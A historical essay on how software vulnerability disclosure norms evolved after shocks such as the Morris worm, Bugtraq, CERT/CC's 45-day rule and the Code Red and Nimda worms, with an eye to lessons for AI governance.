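# How fast security institutions changed their disclosure rules after shocks, and what that suggests for AI governance

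## How software flaws are reported, and how to measure the speed of a rule change

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about one. Disclosure rules determine who hears about the flaw, in what order, how soon and in how much detail. Researchers, software companies, emergency response teams, standards bodies and legislators have each written some of these rules. Since 1988 they have repeatedly had to revise them after sudden events: computer worms, thefts of government hacking tools, surges in reports and, in 2026, AI models that find flaws in bulk. Governments and AI developers now have to write rules for a technology that changes within months, and the dates of those earlier revisions are evidence of how fast institutions can change their rules.

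### From discovery to publication

Suppose that on 1 March a researcher is testing a program that offices use to exchange files. She notices that a very long file name spills over into the part of the computer's memory that controls what the program does next, and that a carefully built name lets her run any command on a stranger's computer. She writes forty lines of code that do this reliably. This code is an exploit, meaning working code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. She is the finder, and she may be the only person who knows about the flaw, but she cannot be sure, because someone else, possibly a thief, can always find it independently. Specialists call this rediscovery.

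On 3 March she writes to the vendor, the company that makes the program. Its engineers have to reproduce the fault, trace the cause and write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Then they have to check that the patch breaks nothing else in any version still in use. Suppose three other companies have copied the faulty code into their own products. The finder doesn't know who they are, so she turns to a coordinator, a body that passes reports between finders and vendors. The coordinator finds the companies, and everyone agrees to an embargo, meaning that nobody will disclose the vulnerability before 10 May. The 68 days from her report to that date are the disclosure window.

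On 10 May the vendors release their patches and she publishes her account. The flaw has an identifier in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Staff at the US government's National Vulnerability Database add a severity score and a list of affected products.

Users are still exposed after a patch is released, since it protects only those who install it. Some offices install it the same day, some months later and some never. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and work back to the flaw. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a race between users and attackers. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program that ran on Unix, then the most common operating system on the Internet. Other Unix vendors had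 not released one. Over the next two months, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at the Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre's managers had installed Berkeley's patch on many machines but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore was waiting for a patch from a different vendor and could not fix the program itself because it did not have the source code.

In the invented case, publishing before a patch existed would have affected everyone. The finder would gain credit and a way to put pressure on a vendor that ignored her, but she might be blamed if someone used her work to do harm. The vendor would lose time it badly needed. Officials of one company told GAO that a single fix could require about twelve separate patches, because the company sold several designs of computer and each ran several versions of Unix, and that sending a patch to thousands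 of customers could cost millions of dollars. A coordinator that published early would warn everyone at once, but vendors might then stop sharing information with it. Users with skilled staff could switch off the faulty feature, but other users would learn only that they were in danger. Publication would teach some attackers how to exploit the flaw, though any who had already found it would lose the advantage of surprise. Much of the dispute over timing is therefore about whether someone else has already found the flaw, which the finder can seldom tell.

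Under secret reporting, the finder tells the vendor or a closed circle of trusted specialists, and nobody publishes the details. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, whether or not a patch exists. In coordinated disclosure, which the invented case followed, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against secrecy even when no patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that others discover and publish flaws all the time, and that finders who see no responsible channel for publication often release everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

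### Rules, shocks and lags

Disclosure rules differ in who writes them and in what happens to people who break them. A norm is a rule of conduct that the parties expect of one another, whether or not it is written down or enforced by law, such as the rule that a finder should warn the vendor before the public. A company policy binds only the company that adopts it, though it also lets outsiders know what to expect. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the example of Microsoft's 2010 policy on coordinated disclosure. It also dates to 2014 a technical standard, ISO/IEC 29147, which guides vendors on receiving reports and announcing fixes. A vendor can ignore a technical standard without breaking any law. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of security response teams, points out that standards are agreements that do not enforce themselves and take effect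 once people build them into working institutions. A government can compel people to obey a law. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an early legal duty to report incidents involving AI.

A practice can pass through all these forms over decades, so the same institutions can look quick or slow depending on which date a writer quotes.

The events that trigger such changes can be grouped as capability shocks, which are sudden increases in what attackers or finders can do, or sudden public demonstrations of it, that make existing rules inadequate. This is an analyst's term; the people who dealt with these events spoke of worms, leaks and backlogs. The shocks cause two different problems. When attackers become more capable, defenders have less time, so a patch that could safely wait a month must be installed within a day. When the number of reports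 jumps, the rules can fail even if attackers are no stronger, because someone has to read, reproduce and rank each report. Solving one problem can worsen the other, since a shorter disclosure window makes sense against faster attackers but hurts a vendor with a thousand unread reports.

Dating a shock takes judgement, because the ability may exist for years before insiders notice it, and insiders may know for years before the public does. Counting from the public event gives the shortest lag and the easiest one to check.

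The adaptation lag is the time from the shock to a stated step, and three steps are worth timing separately:

- the first rule, when a body whose practice others follow first changes its written policy;
- general adoption, when most of the parties concerned follow the new rule;
- the binding rule, when a law or government order requires it.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help, onto the Internet. The Internet then linked some 60,000 computers, chiefly for research. According to Slayton and Clarke, Morris had intended a harmless experiment. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford 1991) describes how the program collected information about other machines and their users, broke into those machines through flaws in their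 software and copied itself across. Each copy then did the same.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, describes four ways it got into computers. The mail program sendmail had a debugging feature that let the sender of a message run commands on the receiving computer. A second program, fingerd, which gave out public information about users, did not check the length of requests, so an over-long request could overwrite memory and start code of the sender's choosing. The worm also guessed passwords, trying variations on the user's name and then words from a built-in list of 432. Finally, it used the lists of "trusted" machines from which many computers accepted connections without a password. The worm destroyed no data, but because of a programming mistake, the code that should have stopped it from infecting the same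 machine twice seldom worked, and copies piled up until the computers had no capacity left for anything else.

Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected, and the evidence supports only a range of 1,000 to 6,000. The usual figure is 6,000, a tenth of the network. GAO traced it to an estimate that 10 per cent of the machines at MIT had caught the worm. That percentage was then applied to the whole Internet, even though other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The FBI's anniversary article, *The Morris Worm* (2018), still gave the estimate of 6,000 thirty years later.

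Sources disagree about when the worm started. The chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) lists Cornell detecting it at 5 p.m., whereas the FBI put its release, from a computer at MIT, at about 8:30 p.m. A few hours make no difference to a lag of weeks. The history of the sendmail feature makes the start date harder to choose. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people told Berkeley about the feature when an earlier version of its Unix came out, but the next version still left it switched on. Private reporting had not produced a repair, and by November 1988 those few people had known about the danger for years. The reason to count from 2 November is that from that night the people who ran and paid for the network could no longer overlook the danger.

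The repair was fast and improvised. Programmers at Berkeley posted a first fix for sendmail early the next morning and one for fingerd around midnight, and by Friday evening, 4 November, most sites were clean. Getting word out was harder than writing the fixes. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, according to the Department of Defense chronology, partly because many sites had shut off their mail to keep the worm out. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no Unix expert to judge between them. Programmers who received a patch wondered whether it was another virus. The effort held together because many of the programmers already knew each other.

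### Founding CERT/CC and FIRST

Officials acted on that weakness within days. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, gathered more than 75 researchers and administrators, who called for a coordination centre. The same day two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that created the Internet, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" with three tiers, the top one for generals and admirals. DARPA set up something much smaller. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, on 14 November, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. This became the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre is CERT/CC.

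| Step | Date | Time since the worm |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA officials propose a response team | 8 November 1988 | 6 days |
| DARPA and the institute agree to start one | 14 November 1988 | 12 days |
| The Defense Department announces CERT/CC | 6 December 1988 | 34 days |
| The Internet Activities Board issues a statement of ethics | February 1989 | 3 months |
| Response teams hold their first workshop | July and August 1989 | about 9 months |
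| Eleven teams form the "CERT System" | 1990 | 1 to 2 years |
| The CERT System becomes FIRST | 1992 | 3 to 4 years |
| Response teams publish common standards of conduct | June 1998 | 9 years 7 months |

The announcement is hard to date. Slayton and Clarke place it on 6 December, but a surviving copy of DARPA's text (1988) is dated 13 December.

The founders moved quickly because they needed little to start. DARPA sponsored the network, the institute already worked for the Pentagon, and the two drew up a charter on what Slayton and Clarke quote as "a handshake agreement". The first call came in on the night of the announcement. By the end of that week the manager, Richard Pethia, had four people working part-time. Some had no experience in security, so they answered the phones, took notes and passed them to someone who did. The charter promised a single point of contact for computer emergencies,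 which users had lacked on 3 November, when they did not know where to report the worm. People who find flaws in AI systems are in much the same position now. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. They found that researchers often do not know where to send a report, and that four of the twelve systems did not coordinate with other organisations.

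Defense officials had less success with a more ambitious plan for a national centre under the National Computer Security Center and the government's standards institute, with DARPA's team as the prototype. In June 1989 GAO was still recommending that the government create a central body for Internet security. GAO noted that CERT/CC had no authority and could only make recommendations.

The time from a shock to the first rule depends on the subject of the rule. The first rule on emergency response took between 12 and 34 days. The first rule on user conduct came after three months, when the Internet Activities Board, a technical group concerned with the network's standards, declared break-ins and deliberate disruption unethical.

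General adoption also depends on whom one counts. Eleven teams joined the CERT System in 1990, nine of them from US government agencies. The name made it sound like a network run from Pittsburgh, and in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. When the standards institute announced the forum in March 1993, only five of its 21 teams came from outside the United States, all of them European. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American ones in 2002 and African ones in 2010. The new arrangement therefore spread within the US government in about two years but took more than twenty to spread across the world. The two-year figure also depends on the starting point. A few months after the first workshop, a worm called WANK spread through a different network, DECnet, and teams at separate sites made small errors that hid from them that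 they were all studying the same program. Slayton and Clarke treat that episode as part of the reason for the CERT System, and if it is the starting point, the lag shrinks to about a year.

The only relevant federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, predated the worm. It dealt with intruders, and Morris became the first person convicted under it. No law required vendors to issue patches or administrators to install them, and no law specified when someone who found a flaw should disclose it.

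There was also no agreement on what CERT/CC should do with the flaws it heard about, and the argument had begun before the team existed. By the morning of 4 November, programmers at MIT and Berkeley had translated the worm back into readable code. Eichin and Rochlis write that the programmers kept the code to themselves for fear that someone would release a more damaging version before enough sites had closed the holes, and instead published a detailed explanation of how the worm worked. At Purdue University, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford had made copies of the program and a partial translation available to others, but the university took them down at the request of the National Computer Security Center. In the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*, published ten days after the worm, Spafford shared the government's worry about a more dangerous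 successor but called the attempt at control "a losing battle" because hundreds of copies were already out. He also thought that people who ran infected machines had a fair claim to see the code, because they needed to be sure they had found every hole.

Vendors had no common practice either. Sun Microsystems reportedly published a fix within five days, while several others had still not supplied one after more than a month. Some vendors sent out a patch as soon as they learned of a flaw, and others held it for the next software release, which could be six to nine months away. In June 1989 GAO listed a policy on fixes among the issues a central body still needed to address. More than a decade passed after the worm before CERT/CC committed to publishing flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch was available.

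## Full disclosure against secret reporting, 1989 to 2000

### How CERT/CC handled a report

For most of the 1990s CERT/CC passed reports of vulnerabilities to vendors and usually told the public nothing until at least one vendor had a fix. Paul Vixie (1994), who maintained BIND, the program that much of the Internet used to translate machine names into addresses, described the usual sequence on the public mailing list Bugtraq. An attacker finds a hole and other attackers begin to use it. Eventually a defender notices and tells CERT/CC, which tells the vendors. Some vendors put a patch together and others ignore the warning. CERT/CC then announces the hole without details and points users to the patches and any workaround. Attackers who had not heard of the hole now learn of it too. Vixie meant this as a defence of CERT/CC, which he thought did a good service if it could reach the vendors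 before everyone knew.

CERT/CC had reasons to be discreet, because it could not make a vendor do anything and a vendor that distrusted it could stop answering. Its partners were also closed. Slayton and Clarke describe how FIRST, the forum of response teams, admitted a new team only after an existing member had nominated it and two-thirds of the steering committee had agreed. Members spoke most freely at technical meetings that excluded the public. Outsiders might not know about these arrangements. In September 2000 a Bugtraq subscriber mentioned that FIRST had a channel through which competing vendors could coordinate their announcements. Alfred Huger (2000) of SecurityFocus, the company that by then ran Bugtraq, replied that neither he nor the several smaller vendors he had asked had heard of it.

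Administrators complained most about the advisories. Several vendors and many volunteers had built their systems from the same Berkeley code, so a flaw in that code could turn up almost anywhere. A typical advisory named a faulty program and listed the vendors that had patches. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed with another subscriber that this was useless to people whose vendor was not listed, because they could not tell whether their own copy had the flaw. Leaving out the details did not keep the flaws secret very well either. James Chacon (1994), at Kansas State University, wrote that he had worked back from a fair number of CERT/CC's announcements to the flaws themselves and demonstrated them to colleagues. He thought the announcements only delayed people from learning that a bug existed.

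Some also suspected that CERT/CC knew of many flaws it never announced. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Microsoft security, recalled in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws* "a constant belief that CERT knew of things" and that it told only the vendor.

### Bugtraq, SATAN and the L0pht

People who wanted more than an advisory first turned to private exchanges. According to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a security specialist's account of the period, people had traded vulnerabilities in secret long before CERT/CC existed. Some of the trade moved to mailing lists with restricted membership. Zardoz, one of the best known, ran from 1989 to 1991 and accepted subscribers only by application. Hackers went after its archive because it listed flaws that many sites had not fixed.

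Scott Chasin opened Bugtraq on 5 November 1993, and anyone could join. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman, who interviewed dozens of hackers, is the most detailed history of what followed. According to Goerzen and Coleman, Chasin wrote in his welcome message that the list was for "defining, recognizing, and preventing use of security holes", not for breaking into systems. The list had no moderator, so anyone who found a flaw could report it directly to all the readers. The first message in the archive, by a hacker named Peter Shipley, had the number of a recent CERT/CC advisory as its subject line. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for supplying exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Staff at NASA and the Mitre Corporation wrote to the list from their work addresses, alongside hackers who used pseudonyms.

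Chasin introduced moderation on 5 June 1995 because of what he called a ridiculous amount of noise. Later moderators also kept out stolen credit card numbers and exploits containing hidden hostile code. The list had by then become a standard place to publish. The CVE and NVD records contain more than 120,000 references to Bugtraq and its website, according to the press release for the list's revival in August 2026 (Bugtraq, 2026).

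The next change came from a program called SATAN, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in April 1995. Their 1993 paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, had shown administrators how an intruder would approach their machines and announced the tool. SATAN probed the computers on a network and listed their known weaknesses. Critics pointed out that CERT/CC had already announced most of these weaknesses, but the scans showed how many sites had never acted on the advisories. In flyingpenguin's view, the tool mattered more to vendors than any individual disclosure, because a vendor could use lawyers and engineers to dispute a researcher's claim but could do little about a free program that any customer could run at any time. Hewlett-Packard sent out a notice about SATAN before its release.

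From the mid-1990s, hackers concentrated on Microsoft. Windows NT, which the company sold as a more secure alternative to Unix, drew so many reports of flaws that Cooper started a separate list for it, NTBugtraq, in 1997. That March the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator rights copy every user's password in scrambled form. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and said it only highlighted the need to protect administrator accounts. The L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, released L0phtCrack, which recovered the original passwords from the scrambled ones. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) reprinted a mock exchange from the group's website in which Microsoft dismisses a vulnerability as entirely theoretical and the L0pht answers that it has been "making the theoretical practical since 1992".

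In July 1997, between two hacker conferences in Las Vegas, Microsoft employees had dinner with three of the company's loudest critics. Its marketing director for Windows NT told a trade newspaper that hackers did a service and that Microsoft was listening. Peiter Zatko, the best-known member of the hacker group the L0pht, had the impression that someone had forced the Microsoft employees to attend. A few weeks later the L0pht mailed out a new version of its password tool with the technical details and a string of insults. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, followed with Back Orifice, a program that gave its user remote control of a Windows machine. Microsoft kept blaming the hackers for some years. Bill Gates did not declare security the company's highest priority until 2002, a slow response to a campaign that was supposed to produce quick fixes.

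### The argument for publishing everything

Supporters of full disclosure rarely set out their reasoning in order, but most of what they wrote rests on three claims.

1. Vendors fix flaws slowly, or never, unless the public knows about them.
2. For any given flaw, some attackers probably know about it already, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant.
3. Defenders need the details, and sometimes a working exploit, to tell whether they are exposed and to protect themselves before a patch arrives.

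If all three claims are true, publishing immediately does little harm. But if attackers do not already know about the flaw, publication helps them attack, and the case for it depends entirely on the other two claims.

Supporters of full disclosure based their claim about vendors on experience. In December 1994 Bugtraq subscribers were arguing over 8lgm, a group that published advisories with exploit scripts. David Miller (1994) preferred 8lgm to CERT/CC because 8lgm's threat to publish soon was credible enough to make vendors react. In 2000 Elias Levy, the chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, told Government Technology that many vendors would still call a problem merely theoretical until somebody wrote an exploit. *A Note on Security Disclosures*, published in the magazine of USENIX, an association of system administrators, attributed the full disclosure movement to vendors' "notoriously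 bad track record" in handling bugs. But Eugene Spafford of Purdue had written to Bugtraq in May 1994 that, although some vendors were slow, few would respond faster, or at all, because of wide disclosure.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source companies.

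The raw data seem to show the opposite. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalysed data the team had released for 2001 to 2003 and found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. The likely reason is that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. An analyst has to adjust for severity before comparing the two groups.

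The Shape of Code modelled patch times using severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. It covered 2,242 records, 2,081 of which ended in a patch. The post concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer on average when the report was private, with a gap of about 90 per cent for minor flaws and 13 per cent for severe ones. A revised model put the average at 63 per cent. These estimates are not very reliable, because the first model fitted the data poorly and the post acknowledged some hand-waving in the averages. The direction also looks wrong. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a multiplier of 1.35 for private reports would ordinarily mean that patches arrived sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients favour private reporting in 2001 and 2002 and publication in 2003.

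The best evidence that pressure speeds up vendors is therefore the original study, and its result depends a good deal on how one adjusts for finders' choices. The study also supports a weaker claim than the one activists made, since vendors did patch flaws that nobody had published. Data from 2001 to 2003 cannot show whether they would have done so without Bugtraq, because by then every vendor had reason to expect that a private report might become public.

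### Who already knew, and who needed to know

The claim that attackers already know about a flaw rests on the likelihood of rediscovery. According to an article in USENIX's magazine (1999), if one person finds a problem, someone else has probably found it or will. On Bugtraq, one subscriber objected that intruders were using 8lgm's advisories to take over machines and wipe files. Jason Matthews (1994) replied that if only the people who write exploits had them, everyone else, including CERT/CC, would learn about them only after the damage was done.

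Marcus Ranum, who ran a company that made intrusion-detection software, thought this left out how many more people could attack systems once someone gave them a tool. At the Black Hat conference in July 2000, he said full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning intruders who run other people's programs but cannot write their own. He compared people who wrote such tools to weapons dealers.

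CERT/CC's own records give him a good deal of support. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) took the three vulnerabilities with the most reported incidents between 1996 and 1999 and plotted confirmed intrusions against the dates when each flaw became known, when a correction became available and when somebody automated the attack. One was in phf, a program that came with popular web servers and looked up entries in a staff directory. It failed to filter out one character, which let visitors run commands on the server. Jennifer Myers posted the details to Bugtraq on 5 February 1996, and IBM, CERT/CC and its Australian counterpart issued advisories with corrections over the next few weeks. Few intrusions followed at first. The first known attack script appeared in June, and intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998.

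A fix was available for most of that time. The record therefore suggests that publishing details did less harm than publishing a script, and that both would have done less harm if administrators had installed the fix. Most of the damage came later, from people who needed help to exploit the flaws. Some attackers may still know about flaws early, because skilled intruders who use a flaw quietly seldom appear in reports. The three cases are limited evidence because the authors chose the worst ones, two of the three authors worked at CERT/CC, and the data include only what victims decided to report.

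A mail server flaw, also in the study, shows how little time a vague warning could gain. On 10 July 1998 a developer at the University of Washington announced that there was a problem and linked to a fix, but withheld the details. Six days later an anonymous writer posted the details to Bugtraq with a working script. CERT/CC published its advisory four days after that. The researchers rarely saw the order CERT/CC preferred, in which a patch is followed by an advisory and no script is ever published.

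People disagreed about the need for details partly because they had different defenders in mind. An administrator who ran unusual software, or maintained a free program derived from Berkeley's, could use a full description to repair it at once. Levy added that an exploit was often the clearest way to explain a problem. Spafford was thinking of the many administrators who had probably worked with Unix for less than a year and needed announcements they could follow without further help. He expected experts to be unhappy with any level of detail. In a December 1994 debate reproduced by flyingpenguin, another writer asked for patience so that people in distant parts of the world could hear of a fix and protect their systems before attack scripts circulated. He admitted that handing out corrected source code came close to disclosure anyway.

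That same month, Matthews quoted a subscriber who took a middle position, asking 8lgm to publish the details of each bug, with fragments of source code, but not a ready-to-run attack. CERT/CC adopted a similar policy nearly six years later.

### RFPolicy and the 45-day rule

The first widely noticed written rule came from a hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy, who announced a disclosure policy on Bugtraq on 12 June 2000. Vendors kept telling him that nobody had given them a chance, or that an unwritten standard obliged finders to notify them some number of days ahead. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000), he said that he would write down what he was going to do, that others could copy it, and that he had no intention of imposing it on anyone. The University of Fribourg's archive on the history of disclosure records the policy as the first known attempt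 to formalise how finders deal with vendors.

The first version of Rain Forest Puppy's policy gave a vendor two days to respond and set a five-day wait before publication. After receiving more than 400 suggestions, he posted a revision in October, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000). It gave the vendor five working days, by the finder's calendar, to answer the finder's email, and then required a progress report at least every five working days. If the vendor went silent, the finder could publish, but a vendor that kept communicating could have as long as it reasonably needed. The deadlines therefore depended on whether the vendor replied, which a finder could observe, while the time needed for a repair was left to negotiation. In return, the vendor should credit the finder. Rain Forest Puppy discouraged finders from asking for money, which could look like extortion.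 If a vendor warned the public first, the finder could publish everything, on the ground that partial warnings only sent other researchers looking for the same flaw. The policy placed no limit on what a finder could publish, including exploits.

CERT/CC changed its disclosure policy before that revision was out. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability team, announced the change on Bugtraq on 3 October 2000 in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000). From 9 October, CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch or workaround existed. It expected the first results around 20 November. The worst flaws would still get an advisory, and the rest would get a shorter vulnerability note.

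CERT/CC would publish sooner if it had evidence that attackers were using a flaw or if the threat was especially serious. It would wait longer if the fix required changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It would tell vendors the publication date beforehand, and they could negotiate a different one. If a vendor disagreed with its assessment, CERT/CC would publish the vendor's comments too. It would publicly credit finders unless they declined.

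In the questions and answers that accompanied the policy, CERT/CC (2000) said it had not moved to full disclosure if that meant distributing exploits. In its experience, few people benefited from having an exploit available compared with the number harmed by its misuse. It would, however, publish information it might previously have withheld. It chose 45 days rather than 30, 15 or none because 45 was already difficult for a large organisation to meet and a shorter deadline would not realistically help. CERT/CC offered no measurements of repair times, so the number seems to have been a judgement about what vendors could manage. Its current policy repeats this explanation almost word for word.

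Reactions to the policy were mixed. Allan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, which trained system administrators, objected that attackers "don't need 45 days", though he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy everyone. Levy called it a step in the right direction. Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2000), a column for government computer staff, judged the policy a well-crafted compromise between the two camps that did not settle their dispute, since customers still did not trust vendors to fix holes voluntarily.

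### Why it took almost seven years

The 45-day rule took effect on 9 October 2000, six years, eleven months and four days after Bugtraq opened on 5 November 1993. Bugtraq's opening was hardly a shock like the Morris worm, and the lag could reasonably be measured from other dates.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the 45-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department announces CERT/CC | 6 December 1988 | 11 years 10 months |
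| Bugtraq opens | 5 November 1993 | 6 years 11 months |
| Farmer and Venema release SATAN | April 1995 | 5 years 6 months |
| Allison releases pwdump | March 1997 | 3 years 7 months |
| Rain Forest Puppy announces RFPolicy | 12 June 2000 | 119 days |

The start of Bugtraq is the better point to count from, because from then on anyone could compare CERT/CC's practice with a public alternative. Counting from the last row would make CERT/CC look nearly as quick as it was in 1988, but Hernan did not mention RFPolicy when he announced the rule, and CERT/CC's explanation cited neither that policy nor any particular attack.

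Much of the delay came from the absence of a crisis. The 1988 worm struck sites across the country on the same night, and the response was to create a new office, which took nothing away from anyone. Slow patches and thin advisories harmed thousands of sites at different times, and each site could see only its own share of the harm. A deadline would also have restricted vendors, and CERT/CC depended on their goodwill. Bugtraq may have eased the pressure on CERT/CC for a while, because administrators who disliked its advisories could subscribe to the list instead of arguing for changes. Bugtraq's effect on CERT/CC's standing took longer to appear, but by the autumn of 2000 three of CERT/CC's last four advisories referred readers to SecurityFocus for more information.

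Corey Cohen, a member of CERT/CC's technical staff, gave a more mundane reason. He told Government Technology that limited staff and money had confined CERT/CC to the problems that affected the most people, and that the new policy was largely about publishing the rest. A year later, in *Full Disclosure* (Lyman, 2001), Hernan said he expected 3,000 new vulnerabilities that year. At twenty minutes each, just evaluating them would take 1,000 hours, or half of one person's working year.

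Levy gave another explanation, a "changing of the guard" at CERT/CC, which was hiring younger programmers who had grown up with full disclosure. This fits the account in Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* of how hackers spent a decade making themselves acceptable as professionals. They did it partly by publishing flaws openly, under rules they negotiated as they went, and partly by working on their public image, using the labels of black, white and grey hats to show how far each would go outside the law. Some dropped their pseudonyms so they could take credit for their work on job applications. In 2000 the L0pht merged into @stake, a security company that advertised the hackers on its payroll. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* credits hackers and vendors together with drafting the coordinated disclosure policies that followed.

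Their account relies heavily on the memories of people who came out of the story well, and CERT/CC's own explanation doesn't mention hackers' respectability. Still, the 45-day rule would have been hard to operate without that respectability. CERT/CC was asking finders to wait six weeks in return for being credited, which matters only to people building a reputation under a name that employers recognise. CERT/CC also needed people to consult. Lemos reported that it was discussing the matter with the major security companies, which by then employed the people who had been posting exploits. Rain Forest Puppy's four named advisers on the first version of RFPolicy included Cooper of NTBugtraq, a L0pht member who had moved to @stake, and the moderator of Bugtraq, the kind of people many officials would have regarded as suspects in 1993.

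Both rules were voluntary. In the week of CERT/CC's announcement, the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours' notice, and SecurityFocus continued to post exploits. An essay that Linux Today's *Smart Partner* excerpted that October argued that CERT/CC could now shape disclosure standards in ways that mailing lists could not, because it was one of the few widely trusted bodies in the field. A year later, Lyman wrote that there were still no rules on how much time to give a vendor.

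## The search for a shared disclosure standard, 2001 to 2014

### Code Red and Nimda

Nine months after CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule, two worms revived the argument over how much the finders of security flaws should publish. Both exploited flaws in Microsoft software that the company had already patched.

The first worm, Code Red, used a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. A component that handled search requests did not check their length, so an attacker could take complete control of the server with a carefully composed over-long request. Windows 2000 Server installed the component by default, and many owners had it without using it. The security company eEye reported the flaw to Microsoft. On 18 June 2001 eEye published its description, and Microsoft released a patch with its bulletin *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001).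 *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, dates the patch to 26 June, but the bulletin's revision history begins on 18 June.

The worm appeared on 12 July. Each copy attacked a list of random addresses, but a programming mistake made every copy generate the same list, so they kept trying the same machines. On 19 July a version without the mistake infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Moore and colleagues, who counted the worm's probes as they reached research networks, measured a peak of 2,000 infections a minute. Most of the victims were home users and small businesses.

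Infected machines also tried to flood the White House website. GAO's *Information Security* (2001), testimony to Congress on 29 August, describes how the White House changed its site's numerical address, the Defense Department briefly shut down its public websites and FedEx delivered packages late. By then the research firm Computer Economics had put the cost above $2.4 billion. Its *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) later estimated $2.62 billion for Code Red and its variants and $635 million for Nimda. These figures are rough because they include the time staff spent inspecting servers and the working time users lost.

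Nimda arrived on 18 September 2001. According to the advisory CERT/CC (2001) issued that day, it spread through email, shared folders and infected web pages. It also looked for web servers with known flaws and for back doors that another worm, Code Red II, had left in August. *Nimda Worm*, a notice sent out during the outbreak, listed fixes for all the flaws involved. One fix had been available for 13 months, a long time by the standards of the period. Microsoft had released it on 10 August 2000 with *Patch Available for 'File Permission Canonicalization' Vulnerability* (2000). In *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (2000), published that October, Microsoft warned customers about the flaw and explained that the earlier patch already removed it.

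Owners of affected systems had 31 days to patch before Code Red's main outbreak and more than a year before Nimda. A longer disclosure window would not have stopped either worm, because Microsoft had already released the patches. The open question was how much detail the finder of a flaw should publish alongside a patch that many people would not install for months.

### "Information anarchy"

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which the University of Fribourg archive dates to 16 October 2001, four weeks after Nimda. Culp (2001) used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws, regardless of how people might use them. He wrote that Code Red, Nimda and three other recent worms had all used flaws for which such instructions were public, and that some of the worms had copied the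 published code down to the file names.

Culp rejected each benefit that supporters claimed for full disclosure. He argued that administrators could install a patch without knowing how the flaw worked, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. The worms showed that publication had not pushed owners into patching either. If openness about flaws kept leading to attacks, vendors would "find other ways to protect their customers". Many people blamed slow patching on the process itself, and Culp accepted that it needed to be easier. But he reasoned that as long as owners patched slowly, it was all the more important not to give attackers instructions. This was his best argument, because it applied even if vendors were partly to blame.

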